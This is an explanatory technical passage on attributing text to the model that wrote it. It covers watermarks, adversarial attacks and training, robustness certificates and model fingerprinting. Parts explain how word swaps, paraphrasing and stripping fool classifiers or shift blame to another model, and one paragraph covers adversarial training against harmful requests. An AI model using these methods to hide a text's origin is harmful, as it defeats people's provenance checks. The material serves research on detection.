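However, readers sometimes do notice changes. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" might become "plant", "rose" or "prince". Those who read both sentences in English noticed nearly all the changes. But they knew that a noun might change and had just read the first version, so their task was much easier than noticing a change in an unfamiliar article they had no reason to suspect.

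### What programs notice

A program that has both versions of a text can find every changed character, however natural the new wording is. Without the original, it has to look for signs of editing, and it may do this worse than a person. LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, found errors in 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered texts, while participants reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%. Chiang and Lee added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per text to 1,039 grammatical news texts, and LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per text.

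Programs can also detect things that readers can't see. Wang and colleagues use this in their own system, which marks text with Unicode characters that many common platforms don't display. These characters change neither the visible text nor its meaning, so they are a clear exception to both of their premises about small changes to text. A mark made of ordinary words can be just as hard for a reader to see if each word is a natural choice and the signal lies only in the overall pattern.

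### How much room there is for a message

The number of acceptable edits to a text limits how much information those edits can carry. If five words in a sentence each have two acceptable forms, and the choices are independent, the sentence has 2⁵ = 32 versions. Choosing one version conveys log₂ 32 = 5 bits, enough to identify one of 32 data providers. Yu and colleagues hid 100 bits in each GAN image. Hiding that many bits in text would take 20 such sentences, with all five words in each carrying part of the message.

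The image also has spare capacity. With changes of at most one level to each of its 49,152 values, it could in theory carry about 78,000 bits, and a 100-bit message uses roughly a tenth of 1% of that. The encoder can therefore spread each bit across nearly 500 values, which helps it survive cropping or noise. In the sentence, each bit depends on one word, so an editor who swaps that word for the other synonym reverses the bit.

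Short messages also provide weak evidence. An unmarked sentence would match a given 5-bit string by chance once in 32 tries. For the images, the chance was about one in 3.5 million, even with a quarter of the bits wrong. Matching that would take about 22 bits of text, or five such sentences, with every bit right. Headlines and short chatbot answers have too few words for this, though a long article could have enough.

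### Watermarks made of synonyms

Some early text watermarks hid a message in the choice between synonyms. The editor and the investigator share a list of synonym pairs, in which one word of each pair stands for 0 and the other for 1. For example, "big" might be 0 and "large" 1. Wherever a listed word appears in the finished text, the editor uses the word from that pair that matches the next bit of the message. The investigator needs only the list to read the message back from the text.

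A fixed list of synonyms doesn't account for context. "A big house" can become "a large house", but "my big sister" cannot become "my large sister" without changing the meaning. Even when the meaning survives, the result may be a phrase that no fluent writer would choose, because the message determines the word regardless of how well it fits the sentence. An editor can prevent many of these mistakes by checking every swap by hand, but this is impractical for large amounts of text.

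Research on attacks against text classifiers gives some idea of how often automatic synonym lists fail. These attacks have shared techniques with watermarking, and Huq and Pervin describe one that borrowed a natural-language watermarking method from 2001. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps by an attack program that took its synonyms from WordNet, a large database that groups words by meaning. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the original word's sense, and 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. The program was looking for words that would fool a classifier, so these figures don't measure any watermark's error rate. But a watermark that used WordNet without first working out each word's sense would choose from the same synonyms.

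Errors also accumulate as the message gets longer. About half the words will already match the bits they need to carry, so a 20-bit message requires around ten swaps. If 95% of swaps are sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 60%. A 100-bit message requires around 50 swaps, and the chance falls to about 8%. An editor can improve these odds by keeping only the safest pairs on the list, but then fewer words can carry the message and the text has to be longer. Some later watermarks influence a language model's word choice as it writes, so no words have to be replaced afterward.

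## Why do attacks and defences built for images have to be rebuilt for text?

A program that identifies which model wrote a passage is a classifier, so hiding a text's origin is the same task as getting spam past a filter. Researchers have attacked and defended image and text classifiers for years. Their results show in more detail which image methods fail on text, which work after some adaptation, and how much protection is lost in adapting them.

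### How attacks on image classifiers work

An attacker starts with an image x, its correct label y and a classifier with internal settings θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible without moving any colour value by more than a fixed limit ε:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

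Researchers call the set of permitted images a ball of radius ε around the original, although with this measure of distance it is shaped like a box.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple reason why a very small ε can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, so all the changes push the score in the same direction. With n values and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by

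ε · m · n

A 128-by-128 colour picture has 49,152 values. If each value moves by 2 levels out of 255 in the direction that raises the score, and the average absolute weight is 0.001, the score rises by 2 × 0.001 × 49,152, or about 98, although no single value contributes more than a few thousandths. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.4 if all the weights had the same absolute value.

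A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but an attacker who has a copy of it can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. One backward pass through the network gives all 49,152 entries. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to change the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

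A one-step attack treats the network as a weighted sum throughout the ball, which is only approximately right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more in the direction of the attack than in random directions, and concluded that this contradicts the linear explanation. The sum above therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but does not fully explain why real networks fail. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a test in which the one-step attack caused errors on 63% to 69% of pictures whether ε was 2 or 32, so a longer step in the same direction gained little.

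Projected gradient descent works better because it takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the ball, the program moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point, an operation written Π:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better. A defender can therefore use the search to estimate the worst case fairly well.

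### What fails when the input is text

The first problem is that text doesn't allow the small steps that image attacks rely on. A program can represent a word as a one-hot vector, a row of numbers as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Moving 2% of the way from "good" to "fine" gives a row containing 0.98 and 0.02, which doesn't represent any word. The program can still compute a gradient, but the attacker can't take a small step along it. Moving the word's embedding has the same problem. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* points out that the result may not correspond to any word, although an attacker can look for the closest one. After a small move, the closest word will often be the original.

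An attacker who can't change text in small steps has to search through combinations of word changes. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review to be replaced with any of a few similar words, and found that the median review had 10³¹ possible versions. Forty-five replaceable words with five versions each are enough to produce that many. A computer checking a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years to check them all.

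The limit on the size of the change is also harder to define for text. Kuleshov and colleagues give one definition for both images and text, in which an altered input x′ is adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and d(x, x′) ≤ γ, where d is a measure of difference and γ is a limit. For images, d is usually the largest change to any pixel value. For text, there is no formula for "means the same", so researchers have to supply a d that tracks meaning, and the available measures do this poorly.

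Jia and colleagues considered making a classifier treat all similar words as identical, but similarity forms chains in which each word is similar to the next while the first and last words are not. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

None of this makes text classifiers safe. Kuleshov and colleagues tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, on restaurant and shop reviews from the website Yelp. It was right about 94.7% of the time on the originals and 94.5% on randomly altered copies, but only 33.2% on copies in which a search program had chosen the replacements, typically about a tenth of the words. As with pixels, the choice of changes matters far more than their number. (Some of the replacements will have altered the meaning, so the last figure probably exaggerates the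 classifier's faults.)

They also identified a cause of failure that doesn't apply to images. A large vocabulary contains many rare words, and some of them appear mostly in positive or mostly in negative training reviews by chance. If a neutral word occurs in five reviews, and half of all reviews are positive, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five have the same label. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would look like perfect evidence of the reviewer's opinion. An attacker can replace ordinary words with these.

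### Estimating the effect of a swap

Attackers can still use gradients on text if they treat them as a guide to which swaps to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked this out for a news classifier that reads one character at a time. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry of a one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. To a first approximation, the loss therefore changes by

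∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where the two terms are the gradient's entries for the new character and the old one. A 200-character text in a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single replacements. Trying them all would take 13,800 runs of the classifier, but one run forwards and one backwards gives an estimate for every replacement. The program then applies the most promising ones, keeps the ten best partial results and repeats the process.

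This search fooled the news classifier on over 90% of the texts it tried, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. Readers still understood the texts, and their median accuracy at sorting them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Swapping whole words was much harder. When each replacement had to have a similar embedding to the original word and be the same part of speech, Ebrahimi and colleagues found successful one- or two-word attacks for only 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right.

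The gradient gives a first-order estimate of the loss, which is most reliable close to the current input. Replacing a word can move the input much further, because even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, compared three ways of searching for word replacements that fool a classifier of real and fake news, changing at most 20% of the words. Choosing replacements by the gradient alone succeeded on 12.8% of articles. A greedy search, which tests actual replacements and keeps the best one at each step, succeeded on 28.4%. Using the gradient to find influential words and then testing combinations of replacements for them succeeded on 45.4%, in about a fifth of the greedy search's time.

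Lei and colleagues also proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general. This means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Greedy search does have a guarantee when the problem is submodular, which means that each extra change helps less as the attacker makes more of them. If f(S) is the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set S, the condition is

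f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y), whenever Y contains all of X and i is a word outside Y

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase.

The proof covers only two very simple kinds of network. One is a convolutional network whose filters read non-overlapping groups of words, whose final weights are all zero or positive, and whose permitted replacements can only raise the filters' responses. The other is a recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly. The LSTM in Lei and colleagues' experiments had 512 hidden units, so the proof doesn't cover it. For realistic networks, the failure of a greedy attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed.

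### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the classifier. For each training example, the developer finds the most damaging permitted change and then adjusts the settings θ to reduce the loss on that altered example. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

minimise over θ the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that a one-step version can work. It cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% on handwritten digits, with changes that were visible but left the digits legible. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at around 86% to 90%, because random changes rarely point in a damaging direction. In 2017, Mądry's group used the stronger search and reached 89% accuracy under attack on digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

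Text makes the inner step expensive, since every training example needs its own search through word combinations. Jia and colleagues ruled out adversarial training for this reason. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow had earlier avoided the search by leaving the words alone and perturbing their embeddings. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), they joined the embeddings of a text into one long list s and moved it by

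r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s; θ)

They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could make them so large that a move of length ε would have no effect. The method reduced the error rate on ordinary film reviews, and a variant that needs no labels cut it from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Miyato and colleagues stated that they did not intend this as a defence. An attacker types words and presumably has no access to the embedding layer, and the perturbed embeddings don't match any words. Ebrahimi and colleagues later tested how much protection it gives anyway, using attacks that replace real characters:

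| Training method | Errors on unaltered news | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Character changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Perturbing the embeddings helped, but training on real replacements prevented almost three times as many attacks. The comparison favours real replacements somewhat, because the test used the same kind of change. Kuleshov and colleagues got a similar result with their gene classifier. Training on perturbed embeddings raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%, still far below its 94.7% on unaltered genes.

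The protection is partial because of how words are spaced in the embedding. Suppose training makes a classifier give the same answer everywhere within distance 1 of a word's embedding. If an acceptable substitute lies at distance 3, the classifier may still give a different answer for it. A radius of 3 would cover the substitute, but it might also include words that should change the answer. Before adversarial training, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in Miyato and colleagues' model, because the two words appear in similar sentences.

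Training on real altered texts also gives only partial protection. Lei and colleagues added adversarial versions of 20% of their training texts and retrained their models. On news, accuracy under attack rose from 16.5% to 32.7% for the LSTM and from 35.4% to 40.0% for the convolutional network. The adversarial texts came from attacks on the original model, and a new search can find the retrained model's weaknesses.

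Perturbing embeddings has become more popular in training large language models, where searching through tokens at every step takes even more computation. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two such methods in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the general scheme. Projected gradient descent finds a damaging shift δ in the embeddings of a harmful request, and training teaches the model to respond harmlessly despite it. A second loss, computed on ordinary requests, keeps the model useful. The image method works almost unchanged because embeddings can move by any amount.

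It is harder to explain why this should protect against real text. The 2026 paper offers a theoretical account based on how models learn from examples in their prompts. *MixAT* (2025) takes a practical approach, adding some attacks made of real tokens to the continuous ones, with a similar running time. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this combination improved on continuous training alone, as one would expect if embedding perturbations miss some of the changes an attacker can make with words.

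### A guarantee for images

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter the classifier's answer. Without one, a classifier that survives a known attack may still fail against a better one.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained one by adding noise. Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of that answer under noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The answer then cannot change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

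R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64, where colour values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee holds because a small shift in the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. It requires no assumptions about the network. The program estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

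Even for images, the certificates cover only some of the changes that a viewer wouldn't notice. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71%. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by a third of one level out of 255. Moving every value by one whole level, which nobody would see, has a length of about 1.5.

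### Guarantees for words and edits

The noise method needs inputs that can move by fractions. To certify text classifiers, Jia and colleagues adapted a different image technique, interval bound propagation. They first list the permitted substitutes for each word, then draw the smallest box around the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. For word i and embedding coordinate j, the edges of the box are

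lowerᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and upperᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all permitted words w

where φ(w) is the embedding of w. The program then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce. Suppose the final score is 2a − b, with a between 0.3 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest possible score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the highest is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. If any positive score means a favourable review, no combination of substitutes can make the classifier call the review unfavourable.

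A few calculations thus cover all 10³¹ versions of a typical review. The boxes also contain points that match no word, so the program may fail to certify a review even when no real substitution could change its classification. Jia and colleagues limited this problem by training the network, including its embeddings, to keep the bounds tight.

Their best classifier was guaranteed to be correct on every version of 74.2% of reviews. A strong search attack left it correct on 75.0%, so the true figure lies between these two. The same attack left an ordinarily trained network correct on 7.9% of reviews, and one trained with random substitutions on 35.2%. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. It nearly eliminated attacks that change many words, each with a small effect, which are the closest counterpart to the image attack. The attacks that still worked mostly changed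 only a couple of words.

The method doesn't extend easily to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that it gave no usable result for BERT, a much deeper language model, because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

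Substitution certificates don't cover insertions or deletions, which shift all the later words along. Huang and colleagues handled these by replacing Cohen's noise with random deletion. Their program makes many copies of a sequence, deletes each element with probability p, classifies what remains and takes a vote. Suppose the winning answer has probability μ and needs at least ν to win, where ν is normally 1/2. The answer is then safe against any combination of up to

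r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions and substitutions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The idea is easiest to see with substitutions. If an attacker replaces r elements, a random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and what remains is then identical to what the original would have left. The winning answer's probability therefore cannot fall below μ − 1 + pʳ.

Huang and colleagues tested this on malicious software and certified correct answers for 91% of files against changes to 128 bytes. They deleted each byte with 99.5% probability, which still leaves over a thousand bytes of a 250,000-byte program. Prose is much shorter, so the same setting would leave about one word of a 200-word review.

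Such a certificate can also cause a classifier to make mistakes, because edit distance ignores meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier with a certificate for one-word changes would have to give all three the same answer, so it would get at least one wrong.

### Consequences for a classifier that names the source

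That last objection is weaker for attribution. Changing "likes" to "hates" reverses the opinion in a sentence, but it doesn't change which model wrote the rest of the passage. An attribution classifier should usually give the same answer after any light edit, even one that changes the meaning. Its developer can therefore use a certificate based on edit distance without defining "means the same". An attacker still needs that definition, since someone passing off a text normally wants it to keep its meaning.

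The obstacle is the length of the text. At a deletion probability of 90%, Huang and colleagues' formula can certify at most six edits, however confident the classifier is, and an ordinary rewrite makes far more than that. For each vote on a 300-word article, the classifier would also have to recognise a model from about 30 scattered words.

Small changes can also add up in text, as they do in images. Suppose a classifier adds up weak evidence from each word choice, and a passage scores 4 in favour of model A over model B, where 0 means that the two are equally likely. If 60 of its words have acceptable substitutes and each swap moves the score by 0.1 towards B, swapping all of them moves it by 6 and makes B the likelier source. A passage has far fewer words to change than a picture has pixels, but each change can have a much larger effect. An attacker who wants to blame a particular model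 can choose the swaps that favour that model.

Training on perturbed embeddings may still be worthwhile for such a classifier, because it takes little compute and gives some protection. Its developer should measure that protection with edited texts, since a person who submits a passage can change only the words. Testing on shifted embeddings could badly overstate the protection, as it would have for the news classifier that still failed under 87% of attacks. If a certificate is available, the developer can report it alongside the accuracy under the strongest known attack, as Jia and colleagues did. The certificate gives a lower limit, and the accuracy under attack an upper limit, on how often the classifier will withstand the edits that the certificate covers.

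## Can a model be recognised from its text when no mark was added?

Marra and colleagues subtracted and averaged pictures, operations that have no direct equivalent for strings of tokens. But a program can turn each text into numbers, by counting its words and phrases or computing an embedding, and then compare, subtract and average those numbers as freely as pixel values.

### From words to numbers

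Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the words in one model's answers and 5% in another's. A 100-word answer would contain "the" about six times if it came from the first model and five times if it came from the second. Chance typically moves the count by about two, so this one word barely helps tell the models apart. Over 10,000 words, the expected counts are 600 and 500, and chance moves them by only a little over 20, so the difference is easy to detect. A single answer can still be informative because models differ in many words and phrases, and a classifier can add up the weak evidence from all of them.

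TF-IDF, a common way to score terms, multiplies a term's frequency in a text by a factor that is larger for terms found in few texts. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each term under each candidate model, adds up the weighted scores for each model and picks the model with the highest total. Larger neural classifiers learn their own features from the text.

Embeddings permit something closer to Marra and colleagues' subtraction. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave the same prompts to eight models from eight different developers' families. For each prompt, they subtracted the average embedding of all K answers from the embedding of each one:

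e′ₘ = eₘ − (1/K) Σⱼ eⱼ

If the prompt asks about sourdough, all eight embeddings mostly reflect sourdough, and the subtraction removes that shared subject much as a denoising filter removes the scene from a photograph. Subtracting raised the accuracy of a logistic regression from 66.0% to 83.8%, where guessing would score 12.5%. An investigator can rarely use this method, because it requires the original prompt and an answer to it from every candidate model. But the result is good evidence that text contains a signal specific to the model that wrote it, apart from its subject.

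### The habits of chat models

Researchers had found such traces before chatbots became popular. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Munir, Batool and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to identify the language model behind a text, including models that had been fine-tuned (trained further on new material). The best classifier was right 91% to 98% of the time. The candidates were GPT, GPT-2, XLNet and BART, according to *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild* (2021). These models are all far less capable than current ones.

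Models continued to leave recognisable traces in their text as their writing improved. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the figure applies to a past generation.

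The researchers then altered the text in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version to find which features identified the model. Removing punctuation and formatting lowered accuracy only to 95.1%, and shuffling the remaining words into random order lowered it to 88.9%. Shuffling the letters lowered it to 39.1%. Word choice therefore provides most of the information that identifies a model, and grammar and word order add little. A logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "overall" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models. A classifier given only the layout of headings, lists and bold type, with all the words blanked out, reached 73.1%.

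Unlike an image fingerprint, a model's writing habits are visible to readers, but a reader cannot easily tell how much more often one model uses a word such as "certainly" than another does.

Much of the fingerprint seems to come from the last stages of training. Sun and colleagues could tell Llama from Gemma 96.5% of the time, but when they fine-tuned the base versions of both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of a third model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In Yu, Davis and Fritz's experiments with image generators, however, ten GANs trained on the same photographs remained easy to distinguish. Text and images may differ only in degree here, since Modarres and colleagues cite work that also detected differences in random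 starting values or data order from text.

### What survives a rewrite

A model can often be recognised even after its text is paraphrased. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers of the five chat models, and accuracy in identifying the original model was still 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. It fell to 58.1% when the answers were cut to one-paragraph summaries. The models evidently differ in content and level of detail as well as in wording.

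Modarres and colleagues found larger losses with newer models and a simpler classifier. They also tested each answer with its formatting, capitals and punctuation removed. For most answers, they also cut 15 words from each end, where stock openings and closings tend to appear. The table gives accuracy over the eight families.

| Version of the answers | Words and letter sequences | Embedding | Embedding minus average | All standard features |
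|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 67.8% | 50.9% | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully paraphrased | 68.2% | 57.8% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 53.9% | 41.9% | 59.4% | 55.9% |

Even the lowest figure is more than three times chance, but at 55.9% accuracy almost half the attributions are wrong.

Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on text that GPT-4o mini had reworded, so the classifiers could learn what each model's answers look like after that rewording. But an investigator with an anonymous document may not know whether anyone rewrote it, or with what tool. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, tested this harder case with older models. They trained classifiers on original texts by six language models and by people, then had ChatGPT paraphrase the test texts three times in succession. The best classifier's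 F1 score, which is 1 when it attributes every text correctly, was 0.77 on the originals. It fell to 0.33 after one paraphrase, then only slightly further, to 0.31 after two and 0.29 after three.

Yu, Davis and Fritz's image classifier failed in the same way on noisy pictures until they retrained it. In both text and images, a classifier can fail on an alteration it wasn't trained on, even when the alteration leaves a usable fingerprint in place.

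The classifier in Tripto and colleagues' experiment mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, which was one of the candidates. The researchers therefore rescored the results, counting the paraphraser as the author. The first paraphrase then lowered the F1 score by an average of 6.9%, compared with 57.1% when the original writer counted as the author. With Dipper, a paraphrasing program that was not a candidate, the errors were spread more evenly.

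When one model paraphrases another's text, the correct attribution depends on the reason for asking. Tripto and colleagues argue that the original writer should keep the credit when ideas matter most, as in a scientific article, but that a heavy paraphrase should count as the paraphraser's work when the question is about style. A company investigating a leaked report might need to identify both models, but a classifier that returns one name can identify only one.

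### Testing a model against its own predictions

An investigator who can obtain a model's token probabilities doesn't need to train a classifier. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, start from the log-perplexity of a text, which is the average surprise of its N tokens to a model A:

l = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ)

Here p(yₙ) is the probability that A gives to the nth token after reading everything before it. The investigator compares l with the surprise that A's own choices would produce on average at the same positions, which is the entropy of its predictions:

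h = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

If A wrote the text, some tokens are more surprising than expected and others less, and these differences tend to cancel over a long text. The null hypothesis is that A did not write the text, so anyone who attributes it to A must provide the evidence. The test rejects the null hypothesis and attributes the text to A if l and h differ by no more than a chosen tolerance t. A Type I error is attributing a text to A that A did not write, and a Type II error is failing to attribute a text that A did write.

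The test cannot separate every pair of writers. Suppose A always gives three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so that h is about 1.04. Another writer uses the first word half the time and the second word the other half. The average surprise of this writer's words under A is also about 1.04, so the test would attribute the text to A, however long it was. Radvand and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any other writer's average surprise differs from A's entropy by at least a fixed gap s. Their protection against false accusations covers only writers who meet this condition.

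Under this assumption, they prove that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. Their first bound is too loose for ordinary documents. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, it takes well over 100,000 tokens to guarantee that the test misses at most 1% of A's texts. A modified test limits the influence of rare tokens by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 and correcting for the resulting bias. With the tolerance set to s/2, each error rate is then at most

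2 · exp(−N · s² / 95.4)

where s is now the gap after this adjustment. If s is 1, a text of 506 tokens guarantees error rates of at most 1%, and 726 tokens guarantee 0.1%. A gap of 0.5 requires four times as much text, or about 2,000 tokens for the 1% guarantee. Radvand and colleagues consider a gap of 1 typical between human and machine writing, but two related models could be much closer.

To choose between known models, they use a simpler rule that picks the model with the lowest log-perplexity. In tests on 300-token texts from Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen, the rule wrongly named any given model at most 2% of the time. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its encyclopedia-style texts, while the miss rate for the other three models never exceeded 4%.

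The main practical obstacle is getting these probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights, but some commercial services, including Anthropic's Claude, don't supply them. An investigator can estimate them by sampling the next token many times at every position, but a 500-token text with 1,000 samples per position takes half a million draws. When limited to falsely flagging at most 1% of human texts, the test caught 24% of one Qwen model's encyclopedia-style texts using such estimates and 52% using exact probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the researchers knew but an investigator often won't.

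Another solution is to build a stand-in for each candidate model from a collection of its texts. *kNNProxy* (2026) did this for four older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and attributed each text to the model whose stand-in gave it the highest probability. The attribution was correct 84% of the time.

### Relatives, successors and strangers

Accuracy falls when the candidate models resemble one another. Sun and colleagues could identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues told pairs of Llama models apart with 61% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In their most demanding test, they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, then applied the change in the weights at different strengths. The further a version was from its base model, the easier it was to tell the two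 apart, but neighbouring versions of Llama were nearly indistinguishable.

Classifiers also become less accurate on newer versions of a model, and developers release these faster than investigators can collect training texts. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and tested them on the three later ones. The classifier from Sun and colleagues was right 99.6% of the time on the versions it was trained on, but 72.0% of the time on the newer ones. Changing only the kind of writing lowered its accuracy by less than five percentage points, while changing both the version and the kind of writing lowered it to 65.3%.

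Ko and colleagues reduced the loss with ATLAS, which trains a small set of extra weights for each model family to adapt one shared language model to predict that family's text. It then compares how probable each token is under the different sets of weights, and limits how much any one token can count. ATLAS scored 84.3% on new versions and 74.3% when the kind of writing changed as well. It did best among the methods they compared, but it still assigned about one text in four to the wrong family in the harder test.

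A classifier is most likely to make confident mistakes on text from models outside its list of candidates. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training set, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS only on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. They added a rule to reject texts that fit none of the three families well, but it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from each of seven recent models. The same rule rejected about 70% of the texts from two other models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0.

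Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could produce such resemblances. ATLAS matched all six models with publicly known teachers to the right family, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to that family. Ko and colleagues don't assume that DeepSeek or Kimi were trained on outputs from GPT or Claude, and a resemblance alone doesn't prove it. Whatever the cause of the resemblance, an investigator could attribute an unlisted model's text to a listed one, much as Livne and colleagues' image classifier mistook modified generators for related ones that were already known.

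Longer texts and more training data don't always make attribution reliable. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on 928 machine-written books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. With 10 to 30 training books per model, the best methods scored almost perfectly on models in the training set. On books by a model not in that set, one neural classifier did worse in three languages after training on more books, perhaps because its confidence scores had become too high for it to reject any book as unfamiliar. A simpler method that counts short sequences of text improved with more data and did best on this task in five of the six languages, but it failed almost completely when the training and test books were in different languages.

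### Short texts and false accusations

Much everyday text is shorter than the passages in these experiments. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens. Short passages can be enough under good conditions. The 99.6% in Ko and colleagues' tests came from texts of roughly 90 to 220 words. But short passages are nearly useless under bad conditions, and Modarres and colleagues were right 22% to 27% of the time with 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text.

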